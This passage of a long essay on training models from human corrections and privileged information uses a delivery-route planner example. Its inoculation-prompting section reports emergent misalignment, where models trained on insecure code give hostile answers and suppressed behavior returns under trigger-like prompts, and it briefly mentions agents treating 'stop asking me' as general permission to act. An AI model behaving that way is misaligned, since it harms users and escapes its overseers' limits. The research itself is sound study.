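A model can apply a rule too broadly even when the rule includes its condition. The *RLVF* researchers wrote or generated 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They scored how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied (1 is the best possible score) and how much its behavior changed where the feedback did not apply (0 is best).

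| Method | Follows feedback where it applies | Changes behavior elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on answers revised to fit the feedback | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The new method, C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO uses GPT-4 to generate requests that the feedback covers, along with near misses that look similar but fall outside it. If the feedback is to answer Python questions with only code, a near miss might be a request for good C++ libraries. The model revises its answers to the covered requests, and C3PO trains it to prefer the revisions. C3PO also trains it to keep its original answers to the near misses and to unrelated requests.

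These results are from 2024 and a small model, but the 2026 agents described earlier had much the same problem when they treated "stop asking me" as general permission to act. C3PO also depends on GPT-4's ability to infer from the wording where the feedback applies. Given "the road floods after a thaw", GPT-4 could invent sensible near misses, such as a warm week in July, but given only "take the detour", it would have to guess the scope.

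### When an explanation changes the lesson

Some of the strongest evidence that stated reasons matter comes from experiments that change only the explanation and keep the training outputs the same. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, a result the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. As a control, they kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned.

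In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When they reworded the questions to sound like preparation for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. GPT-4o, trained on the same control data, gave only 0.3% misaligned answers, so the effect varies a lot between models.

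Developers who have to train on data with an unwanted trait can use *inoculation prompting*, which deliberately explains the trait by adding an instruction that asks for it. They remove the instruction when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 learned to answer in English, often in capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish with normal capitalization.

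Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment nearly eliminated the broad misbehavior. A prompt in a similar style but without any mention of flaws in the code did not work.

Tan and colleagues suggest that an explanation makes the output less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Under the imitation loss, −log p(a | x), each example raises the score of the recorded action in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that action. If the planner gives the detour a 5% chance, 1 − p is 0.95. If the input includes "washed out today" and this raises the chance to 95%, 1 − p is only 0.05, so training on the trip does little to change the planner's behavior.

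This works only if the model already connects the explanation with the behavior. In another of their experiments, "You are Alice" had no such effect until the researchers taught the model that Alice speaks German.

An explanation can also stop a model from learning a misleading proxy. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and all others were neutral or negative. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse. In another task, the instruction told the model to act as if the user's answer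 was right, and changing the instruction's first word from "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

Behavior trained under an explanation can also appear where the explanation doesn't apply. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the training instruction could bring the unwanted behavior back even when they meant the opposite. Models trained with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" sometimes showed the suppressed persona when told never to adopt unexpected characters. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the instruction was an invented word, and negating it often still triggered the behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives the behavior more strongly the closer the model's internal state is to its state under the training instruction. A planner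 with this weakness might take the detour after reading "the road is not washed out today".

These experiments resemble the driver's correction in an important way, since a model learns something different from the same output when a reason accompanies it. The resemblance is otherwise limited. The explanations were requests that came before the answer, while a driver explains a choice after making it. The same instruction often covered thousands of examples, but drivers' reasons change from day to day. The explanation also doesn't have to be true, since "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked on a dataset of harmless but odd tastes in art and music.

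The researchers also had a different aim. They wanted to keep a bad trait from spreading, whereas the company wants to keep the detour for days when it is needed. The classroom explanation limited the wider effects of the training, but according to Tan and colleagues, models trained with it still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained without it. So leaving "washed out today" in the training data may not be enough to confine the detour to days when somebody reports a washout.

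### Invented reasons

All of this assumes that the stated reason is the real one. The main objection to collecting rationales is that it often won't be:

1. Some of what experts know is tacit, so they can't state it.
2. People who are asked for a reason tend to give a plausible one anyway, and to believe it.
3. A model trained on a stated reason will tend to follow it, whether or not it is what moved the expert.
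4. Rationales can therefore teach a false rule, and this can be worse than teaching none.

The classic evidence for invented reasons is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and they strongly favored the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. The subjects in Polanyi's example who anticipated electric shocks but named the wrong syllables made a similar mistake.

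Models also appear to follow bad reasons. When Just and colleagues trained a model on reasons whose meaning they had reversed, it lost to the model trained on the original reasons 87% of the time and won 10%. A model trained on reasons shuffled among unrelated examples won less than 1% of the time against that model. The model trained on the original reasons beat one trained without reasons in only about 60% of matchups, so the bad reasons were probably worse than none.

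On the delivery route, suppose the driver unconsciously recognizes the signs of a thaw but says that the road floods after rain. If it rains before a quarter of trips and rain is unrelated to washouts, a planner that detours after rain averages 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 25 = 23.75 minutes. The planner would do better to ignore the driver's explanation and always take the detour, which averages 20 minutes.

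The objection is much weaker for reported facts than for general rules. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people can observe the causes of their own judgements, but accepted that people know many private facts, such as what they have been paying attention to. A driver can report that a colleague phoned about a washout without any insight into their own mind, and the company can check the road. People are most likely to invent a theory when they have a skill they can't put into words, but their corrections can still teach the model by example, without a stated reason.

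When a stated reason is a general rule, the company can test it by comparing the driver's choices in contrasting cases, such as a rainy day with no recent thaw and a dry day after a thaw. If the driver takes the short road on the rainy day and the detour on the dry one, rain is not the reason, even if the driver says it is. Real trips are better tests than imaginary ones, because a driver who believes the rain theory may apply it when answering a hypothetical question.

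The company can also treat the stated reason as one candidate rule and check it against later corrections, as Appelgren and Lascarides do with their rival rules. About 25 of the next 100 trips will follow rain. If the rain theory were true, the driver would take detours on nearly all of those, but the driver will take only seven or eight. A false reason can pass this check if it fits the whole period, as the depot explanation did while only B's road was flooding, so the later corrections should come from different seasons and places.

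Neither check works well if drivers have to give a reason every time, because that encourages them to make reasons up. In the cube experiment, reasons for a quarter of the comparisons gave most of the benefit, which suggests that drivers don't need to explain every correction. They could leave the reason blank.

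## Reasons shown in training but absent in use

A driver often explains what is wrong with a route only after the planner has proposed it, for example by replying that the short road was washed out. The company can still use the reply in training, but the planner may get no such warning before the next trip. Researchers use the term *privileged information* for anything that is available during training but not when the model is used.

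### Learning with a teacher

Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed that a teacher could supply explanations, comments and comparisons along with the training examples. Gavrilov (2012) gives a medical example in *SVM+*, a set of slides on their work. A model must predict the outcome of a treatment after a year from the patient's current symptoms. The training records also show how each patient's symptoms developed over three months, which no doctor can know when the treatment begins.

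Their method builds on the support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes and allows some training examples to fall on the wrong side of it. The privileged information helps identify hard-to-classify examples, so that the boundary doesn't bend to fit them. This information plays no part in the final decision, as Robert and Qader (2026) point out in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of later research. Drivers' reasons could help in the same way. If the log shows that a washout caused Tuesday's detour, the planner is less likely to learn a rule about Tuesdays. It might then need fewer trips to learn the best rule, but that rule still uses only the planner's inputs, so its trips to the village can't average less than 20 minutes.

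Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, describe a second mechanism, which transfers knowledge from the teacher's explanations to the model's decision rule. Language models make this transfer much easier because they can read the explanations.

### One model as both student and teacher

*Self-distillation* trains a model to match its own behavior when it is shown extra information. In early 2026, two groups independently published versions for language models within days of each other, and Robert and Qader count more than two hundred related works by August. The usual procedure has three steps:

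1. The student, which receives only the input x, writes an answer y.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives x and the privileged information c. It writes nothing, but at each position in the student's answer it gives its own probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word).
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The loss adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities over the positions t:

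loss = Σₜ KL( p(· | x, c, y₍before t₎) ‖ p(· | x, y₍before t₎) )

Suppose the planner is a language model that has written "Take the", and the driver later replied that the short road was washed out.

| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability, after reading the reply | Log of teacher's over student's |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.25 |
| detour | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.89 |

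The loss at this position is the average of the last column, weighted by the teacher's probabilities: 0.10 × (−2.25) + 0.90 × 2.89 = 2.38. The gradient for each word's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so training lowers the score of "short" and raises that of "detour" by the same amount. This update applies to the student, whose input doesn't include the reply, so the planner is more likely to propose the detour the next time it receives the same inputs.

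This method gives feedback on every token, whereas a reward at the end of an answer gives one number for hundreds of tokens. The teacher also doesn't need to be a larger model, because its only advantage is the extra information it receives.

### Learning from what users write next

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to ordinary conversations. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes-or-no answer. The model answers yes but adds a sentence, and the user complains. Given the complaint, the teacher assigns the added words a lower probability, so training discourages them.

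The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 follow-up messages. The conversations came from a collection filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for changes. For comparison, the researchers also trained the larger model on the same number of unfiltered conversations. The table shows benchmark scores for both sizes before and after training.

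| Benchmark | 4B model | 8B model | 8B model, unfiltered conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general quality of answers) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and code | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
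| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most of the changes are small, but the follow-ups made a difference, because training the 4B model only to copy the answers in these conversations cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Older models had written those answers, and users were often unhappy with them.

Complaints like the one about water are easy to learn from because they repeat something already in the request. The researchers also tested preferences that the request doesn't mention. They had a language model simulate a user who likes short, casual answers for beginners. After 200 exchanges, another model, given this preference, rated the trained model's answers above the original model's over 95% of the time. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference, the trained model soon adapted.

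The preference was hidden from the model, but it stayed the same across requests until the switch. Averaging over a hidden reason does no harm if the reason never varies. A planner serving one driver could therefore learn that the driver hates narrow lanes. If it served many drivers without knowing who was driving, it would average their preferences.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the method implicitly maximizes a hidden reward r(x, y), the value that the user places on answer y. Their formula, averaged over the follow-ups o that the user might write, is

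log [ p(y | x, o) / p(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where Z is a normalizing term. They describe the assumptions behind it as idealized. The user must favor follow-ups with a higher reward, in exact exponential proportion, and the value of an answer must equal the average reward of the follow-ups it leads to. The model must also revise its answer exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

Even then, Z depends on the answer as well as the request, so the answer with the highest score may not be the one the user values most. If an answer's reward would be the same whatever the user wrote next, the answer scores zero, however high the reward. The benchmark results are better evidence for the method than this argument.

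### Critiques that follow the model's own steps

The form of the privileged information can matter as well as its content. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems and compared two kinds of teacher. One read a reference solution, and the other read a larger model's critique, which copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only what was wrong. With the critiques, the student solved 35.83% of test problems on average, 5.27 percentage points more than with the reference solutions. Reinforcement learning, which only rewarded correct answers, reached 19.72%.

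A reference solution often uses different notation or a different method from the student's. A teacher that has read the solution gives lower probabilities to the student's words even where the student is right, so training discourages correct steps along with mistakes. The aligned critiques lowered the probabilities mainly around the mistake.

This depended on wording the critiques carefully, because language models tend to repeat text in their input. When a critique quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the teacher became more likely to repeat the mistake. When a critique called a step correct without copying it, the teacher could become less likely to produce that step.

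In the delivery route example, "right as far as the church, then take the detour" is closer to an aligned critique than a completely new route is. The evidence is thin because the test had only 30 problems with 12 attempts each, so 5.27 points is 19 attempts. Kara and Ersoy also used those same problems to pick the best checkpoint for each measure. The larger model had read the reference solution before writing its critiques, so the critiques didn't replace the solution as a source of information.

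Researchers have also used reasons for preferences as the privileged information. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), a model learned to judge pairs of answers by imitating a teacher that was shown why one answer was better. It reached 77.7% accuracy with these short reasons and 75.6% with longer lists of criteria that a model had generated. Training only on selected positions raised the figures to 79.0% and 77.7%. The longer lists may have included criteria that had little to do with the preference.

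### Confidence without the solution

A teacher model that is given the answer can also pass on a harmful habit of expressing little uncertainty. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7B reasoning model mathematics problems with and without the solution. Without the solution, it wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer and used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" about 180 times. With the full solution, it wrote fewer than 2,000 tokens and used such words about nine times.

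They then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers of each kind and tested them without solutions.

| Test | Before training | After 800 unaided answers | After 800 answers written with the solution in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.79 | 51.04 | 20.21 |
| AIME25 | 37.92 | 40.00 | 12.71 |
| AMC23 | 89.06 | 87.66 | 57.03 |
| MATH500 | 92.19 | 90.93 | 65.52 |

All 1,600 answers were correct, so wrong answers can't explain the drop. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the model expressing less doubt. A model that has the solution can go straight to the answer, but one that learns to write the same way without the solution commits to its first idea and misses the chance to notice an error. Self-distillation also did harm when the teacher rescored the student's own answers, cutting AIME24 accuracy by about 40% in relative terms.

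To check whether losing these words caused the decline, the researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning and penalized ten words of doubt, even in correct answers. The answers became less accurate, which supports their account, but accuracy fell less than with self-distillation, possibly because doubt can be expressed in other ways. The answers also became shorter, so the check doesn't fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of having less space to work things out.

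The harm also depended on how varied the problems were. Self-distillation had worked well on a chemistry dataset with only six main types of problem. In mathematics, it quickly reached high training scores when Kim and colleagues used at most 128 problems, and it made answers up to eight times shorter. It fell behind reinforcement learning when they used 512. But the models trained on the fewest problems did worst on new problems. A planner trained on a few familiar routes might likewise do very well on those routes and badly on new ones.

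### How much the solution adds

A student can improve through self-distillation without learning anything from the privileged information. Zhang, Chow and colleagues tested this in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (September 2026) by including a teacher that had no solution. Their models can either answer directly or reason at length first. During training, the students answered directly and the teachers reasoned first, so the two still differed when neither had a solution.

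The researchers wrote up the solutions to 5,319 problems in six ways, from the answer alone to the complete reasoning. The table shows how much a small Qwen3 model improved on new problems when it was allowed to reason.

| What the teacher received | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 1.8 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.7 |
| The correct answer | 2.4 |
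| The complete reasoning | 2.4 |
| A polished solution | 3.1 |

Most of the gain therefore came without the right solution. The extra 1.3 points from the polished solution could be due to chance, given the six comparisons. In a second model, the complete reasoning added 2 points halfway through training, but by the end every student compared had fallen below its starting level. Self-distillation made both models worse when students reasoned at length during training instead of answering directly.

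Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanation based on doubt. They removed or reduced the training loss on words such as "wait" and "check" in the student's writing, which should have kept training from discouraging them. The student's use of these words changed by about 1% at most, and its accuracy didn't improve. Teachers also discouraged these words in the setting where students improved. Discouraging doubt is therefore not enough to explain when self-distillation does harm. But they tried this protection only with students that answered directly, so it might work better in the long reasoning where the damage occurs.

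Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found that the solution helped even less. When students answered directly, those whose teachers saw only the problem did better than those whose teachers also saw the solution. The differences were 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 percentage points for three sizes of Qwen3, and only the 1.4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

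The solution did help the teachers solve problems. On 35 problems that the 8B model had failed in all 12 of its earlier attempts, its accuracy was 0% without the solution and 59% with it. But teachers with the solution flagged only 13% to 26% of the partial answers that contained an error. Evidently, a teacher that can reach the right answer can't always find someone else's mistake. This may be why critiques that locate the mistake helped in Kara and Ersoy's experiment.

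Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, cut off a small model's answers partway and let it continue with the solution, like the teacher, or without it, like the student. When the original answer had failed, the model reached a correct answer in 77% of cases with the solution and 37% without it. When the original answer had been correct, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher's advantage is therefore largest on failed answers, where it relies most on information the student lacks.

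They therefore trained mostly on answers that turned out to be correct. This raised accuracy by 3.2 to 3.8 points across three model sizes. Ordinary self-distillation raised it by 3.05 points for the smallest model but only 0.14 for the largest. The delivery company's equivalent would be to train on the trips where the driver accepted the route, which would leave out the corrections.

### Settled and disputed results

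Robert and Qader, whose review covers work up to August 2026, consider three results established:

- Privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when the model is in use.
- A reference solution is among the least transferable kinds of privileged information that researchers have tested.
- Self-distillation can reduce the variety of a model's solutions without lowering its average score.

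For the third, they cite an experiment in which the average success rate rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

The first result is plausible, and the robots described earlier support it, since they succeeded when they could infer what their teachers knew. But it is hard to apply to mathematics, because the review classes a final answer as something the student can't reconstruct, although anyone with enough skill could work it out from the problem. The second result looks less settled since Zhang and colleagues' September study, where a polished solution did at least as well as any other form.

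Published results conflict on whether self-distillation makes models forget more than reinforcement learning does. Researchers also haven't settled which tokens to train on, how to update the teacher, or which kind of privileged information is best. The review covers only mathematics, and most of its sources are recent preprints that tested one family of models with no more than a few billion parameters.

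### What follows from the input

A student that receives only a mathematical problem could in principle find the solution if it were able enough, because the solution follows from the problem. But however able the planner is, it can't work out from the map that a road has washed out.

Hossain and colleagues prove that when the teacher sees information hidden from the student, the student with the lowest loss averages the teacher's probabilities over that information, just as an imitating model averages over an expert's hidden reasons. Some loss always remains if the teacher's choices depend on information the student's inputs don't reveal.

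Suppose the driver reports the state of the short road after every trip. The teacher gives the detour a probability of 90% after reading "washed out" and 5% after reading "clear". The student then learns to give the detour a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 30.5%. If it picks roads with these probabilities, its trips average about 23.5 minutes, the same as for the planner that copied the driver's frequencies without reasons. Some methods, including Kleine Buening and colleagues', compare the teacher's and student's probabilities in the opposite direction. The student would then give the detour a probability of about 20%, and its trips would average 24 minutes.

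Drivers may comment only when something goes wrong. If the planner always proposed the short road and the company trains only on trips with a comment, every comment is about a washout. The student moves toward a 90% chance of taking the detour, and its trips average 20.5 minutes. As with the note that was too broad, this saves time only because washouts cause such long delays. If a washed-out road took 35 minutes, the same training would raise the planner's average from 17.5 minutes to 19.75.

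A teacher that always succeeds may still not improve its student. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which an answer is a string of zeros and ones and is correct only if all the digits are the same. The student picks each digit at random. The teacher is given a hidden digit and repeats it, so it always succeeds. But given what the student has seen at each step, the hidden digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Averaged over the hidden digit, the teacher's choices are therefore as random as the student's, so training changes nothing, even though the student could succeed every time by always writing 1.

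According to *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), performance peaks early in training and then declines, and models start to refer to a reference solution they haven't been given. *DemoPSD* (2026) explains that the useful part of the training signal dominates at first, but later the student learns to associate particular problems with their hidden solutions. The delivery planner might likewise announce a washout that nobody had reported, or memorize which logged trips had one.

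For human corrections, these results suggest that the effect of self-distillation depends on what the person's remark contains.

| Driver's remark | Relation to the planner's inputs | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| "I asked for the fastest route" | The request already says so | The planner follows requests better |
| "This road floods after a thaw" | The inputs show whether there has been a thaw | The planner can learn the rule if the teacher reads it on trips with and without a thaw |
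| "I hate narrow lanes" | Always true of this driver | A planner for this driver can learn it, but a shared planner averages unless it knows who is driving |
| "It was washed out" | Varies between trips with identical inputs | The planner averages over the state of the road, and may later invent washouts |

No published experiment appears to have used human corrections to test the last prediction. The real conversations used by Kleine Buening and colleagues may include all four kinds of remark, but their benchmark scores aren't broken down by kind. Their simulated users had fixed preferences, like the driver who hates narrow lanes.

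A direct test would be to give people a fact that varies from case to case and is missing from the model's inputs, then train the model on their comments. The averaging follows from the mathematics if training runs to completion. The experiment would measure how close real training comes to that average before it stops, and how often the model states hidden facts it wasn't given.

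## Obtaining the missing variable

As long as the planner's inputs are the same on every trip, no method of training on the driver's corrections can bring its average below 20 minutes. The company has to change the inputs. It can measure the state of the road, find out from the driver what the planner is missing, or have the planner consult the driver on each trip.

### What a measurement is worth

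A measurement is useful only if it leads to better choices. Its *value of information* is the expected cost of the best choice without it, minus the expected cost when each choice can depend on the reading. *Value of Information Lattice* (2014) credits this approach to Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. If T(a, U) is the travel time by route a when the road is in state U, and z is the reading, then

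value = minₐ E[T(a, U)] − E_z[ minₐ E[T(a, U) | z] ]

For the planner, the first term is 20 minutes and the second, with perfect information, is 13, so perfect information would save 7 minutes a trip.

A real sensor makes mistakes. Suppose it raises an alarm for 80% of washouts and on 10% of trips when the road is clear. The planner takes the detour if there is an alarm and the short road otherwise.

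| Sensor | Short road | Share of trips | Trip takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Washed out | 24% | 20 minutes |
| Alarm | Clear | 7% | 20 minutes |
| No alarm | Washed out | 6% | 60 minutes |
| No alarm | Clear | 63% | 10 minutes |

The average is 16.1 minutes, so this sensor saves 3.9 minutes a trip. Compared with perfect information, missed washouts add 2.4 minutes a trip and false alarms add 0.7.

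If the sensor caught only 40% of washouts, it would be worth nothing, because its alarms would still predict washouts but would never change the route. The road would still be washed out on 22% of the trips without an alarm. That is above the 20% at which the detour becomes the better choice, so the planner should take the detour whether or not there is an alarm.

The better sensor also helps a planner that only imitates the driver. The driver takes the detour on 77% of trips with an alarm and 9% of trips without one, so copying the most frequent choice for each reading gives the same 16.1 minutes. But the company's old log has no sensor readings, so the company would have to collect new trips or work out the rule from travel times and flood rates, as in this example.

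### Measuring only when it could change the decision

Suppose the planner can instead phone the village and get a reliable answer, which delays the trip by two minutes. If p is the chance of a washout before the call, the answer is worth

min(40p, 10(1 − p)) minutes

When p is below 20%, the planner would take the short road without calling, so the call saves 40 minutes if it reveals a washout. When p is above 20%, the planner would take the detour, so the call saves 10 minutes if the road is clear. The expected saving peaks at 8 minutes when p is 20%.

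In the earlier thaw example, the road was washed out on 90% of trips after a thaw and 10% of other trips. The call is therefore worth one minute after a thaw and four minutes at other times. The planner should phone only when there has been no thaw, even though a washout is then unlikely.

| When the planner phones | Average trip, including calls |
|---|---|
| Never | 16.25 minutes |
| Always | 15 minutes |
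| Only when there has been no thaw | 14.75 minutes |

Researchers call this *active feature acquisition*. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) defines it as deciding, for each case, which measurements to acquire and when to stop and predict, trading accuracy against cost. *AFABench* (2025), a framework for comparing the methods, also allows a group of features, such as a patch of an image, to count as one acquisition. *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* (2026) includes a test on heart patients, where the features come from medical tests priced in Canadian dollars, ranging from routine checks at admission to blood tests and an exercise test. Its method was more accurate than an earlier one that cost about the same per patient.

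Finding the best sequence of measurements is intractable in general, so many methods choose whichever measurement looks most useful next. This can fail when measurements are useful only in combination. In the earlier example where the road floods when exactly one of two sluice gates is open, checking one gate leaves the chance of a flood at 50%, so a method that looks only one step ahead would never make the first check. Checking both shows whether the road is flooded and cuts the average trip from 20 minutes to 15, a net saving of three minutes if each check takes one minute.

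*Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) points out that limiting average spending per case works at least as well as applying the same limit to every case, because the method can spend less on easy cases and more on hard ones.

All these methods select measurements from a list that somebody has already drawn up. They can determine when to check the road, but only if the company already knows the road is worth checking.

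### Asking which variable is missing

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that can learn about variables it didn't know existed. In the main example, the agent chooses seed and fertilizer for barley. One year the crop comes out deformed, and a neighbor explains that a fungus spreads in high temperatures and that fungicide prevents it. The agent had no concept of fungus or fungicide, and would have been unlikely to discover either by planting more barley.

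The agent detects a gap when the evidence seems contradictory. Suppose an expert says that one action was better on one occasion and another action was better later, although everything the agent could observe was the same. The agent assumes the expert is always right, so it concludes that it is missing a variable. It then asks what differed between the two occasions, and the expert might reply that the temperature was high. The agent also asks for an explanation when similar harvests bring different rewards. The expert might then say that bad publicity matters to the farm, as well as yield and protein.

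Each answer introduces at most one new variable, because the number of possible causal graphs grows extremely fast as variables are added. The agent can't observe the new variable in past seasons, so it discards its old counts but keeps the probabilities it estimated from them as a starting point.

The simulations had 21 yes-or-no variables, and the agent started with only two of them. For the problems where the agent did best and worst, the table shows how far its expected reward fell short of the best possible after 3,000 trials and messages. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50.

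| Agent | Shortfall in its best problem | Shortfall in its worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never adds variables | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Asks the expert | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Knows all the variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Too much advice hurt the agent's performance, because each message took the place of a trial. In the agent's best problem, an expert who interrupted after almost every mistake reduced the total reward by 30%.

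A delivery planner could use the same question, asking the driver what was different if he or she accepted the short road on Tuesday but refused it on Thursday with identical inputs. If the driver answered that the road was washed out on Thursday, the company would know to look for a road sensor, whereas if the reason was a bigger van, it would know to add a field for the vehicle. Unlike the expert in the simulations, a real driver may simply have made a mistake, and the question might then prompt an invented reason.

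Innes and colleagues' agent also has an advantage over the planner, because it can observe a variable once it has been told about it. The planner could learn the word "washout" and still be unable to detect one.

The agent and its expert communicated in a formal language, but a language model could now ask such questions in ordinary words. It could also look for the answer in what people have already written. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) describes a 2026 project that trained a language model to extract information from a supervisor's context that complements another agent's recommendation. The planner could similarly read the drivers' messages for reports of floods. If a report arrives before the trip, the planner has the missing variable itself.

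### Teaching a robot a new feature

Sometimes the information is already in the model's inputs, but the model has no feature that represents it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) extends the earlier method for detecting corrections that a robot's features can't explain. When the robot detects such a correction, it asks the person to teach it the missing feature instead of just learning less from the correction.

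In their example, a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. The robot has no feature for distance from the laptop, so it asks for *feature traces*. The person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels safe, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The robot assumes that the new feature φ falls from about 1 to about 0 along each trace. It trains a neural network to predict which of two positions has more of the feature, using the Bradley-Terry formula with φ in place of an overall score. Every earlier position in a trace should score higher than every later one, so the average trace in the experiments, which had 39 positions, gives 741 comparisons. The robot then adds the feature to its reward function and uses the original push to decide how much weight to give it.

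On three tasks, the resulting reward functions were closer to the true ones than those learned from full demonstrations, although the demonstrations contained more data. Twelve people then taught features to a simulated robot. They did somewhat worse than an expert teacher, but reward functions built on their features still outperformed the demonstration method. Most had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify the feature behind their own corrections. A follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also lets people teach features one at a time before any correction, then show the robot how to combine them.

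The network computes each new feature from data the robot already has, which include the positions of its joints and of the objects around it, including the laptop. If the laptop's position weren't in the data, the robot wouldn't know where the laptop was after somebody moved it, no matter how many traces the person provided. A person can therefore use feature traces to teach the robot a pattern that is hard to describe, but not to give it information that its data lack.

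### Features inferred from the same inputs

Another approach uses a language model to fill in what an expert would infer from a case. Li, Shi and Ward (2024) developed one such tool, FLAME, in *Latent Feature Mining for Predictive Model Enhancement with Large Language Models* and tested it on data from a program that diverts offenders from prison. Case managers can often infer things that the records leave out, such as how much social support a client has. Collecting this information directly can raise ethical problems.

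FLAME turns a client's record into a short written profile. With expert input, the researchers wrote 40 examples of reasoning from a profile to a conclusion, and a language model used these to generate about 3,000 more. They trained GPT-3.5 on the examples. The model might infer from a record of unstable work, little schooling and drug problems that a client needs education and substance abuse treatment. An ordinary classifier receives these inferences along with the original record.

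Chicago Booth's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines* reports that the tool identified clients' risk levels with about 75% accuracy, compared with 45% to 60% for conventional models. In hospital data, classifiers predicted where patients would go after discharge with 63% to 65% accuracy, which rose to between 71% and 76% when they were given an inferred rating of patients' social support.

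But the inferred feature contains no new fact about the individual. Li and colleagues define it as Z = g(X), a function of the observed inputs, and it follows that

P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | X)

Anyone who knows X can work out Z, so Z can't improve the best possible prediction. Two clients with the same record get the same inferred needs, apart from random variation in the model's output, even if one has a supportive family and the other has nobody.

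The improvement is possible because ordinary classifiers fall well short of the best possible prediction. They must learn every relationship from a limited number of cases, while experts give FLAME some of them. For the risk levels, the researchers gave FLAME guidance based on the rules for calculating the risk scores, which the conventional models had to learn from data. They also added public information about clients' zip codes, without which the inferred features were much less useful. When they asked GPT-4 for this information from memory, some of its answers were wrong.

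FLAME supplies missing knowledge, which can also help a route planner, as the rule about thaws did. But a language model asked to infer the state of the road from the map and the weather would make the same guess for every trip with the same inputs, or a random one. Li and colleagues also prove that adding a useless feature never worsens a classifier's fit to its training data but can worsen its predictions on new cases. The company should therefore test inferred features on new trips.

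### Intended actions as evidence

A person's choice can reveal something about what she sees, even if she can't explain the choice. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) showed how an algorithm could use a person's intended action without observing the reason for it.

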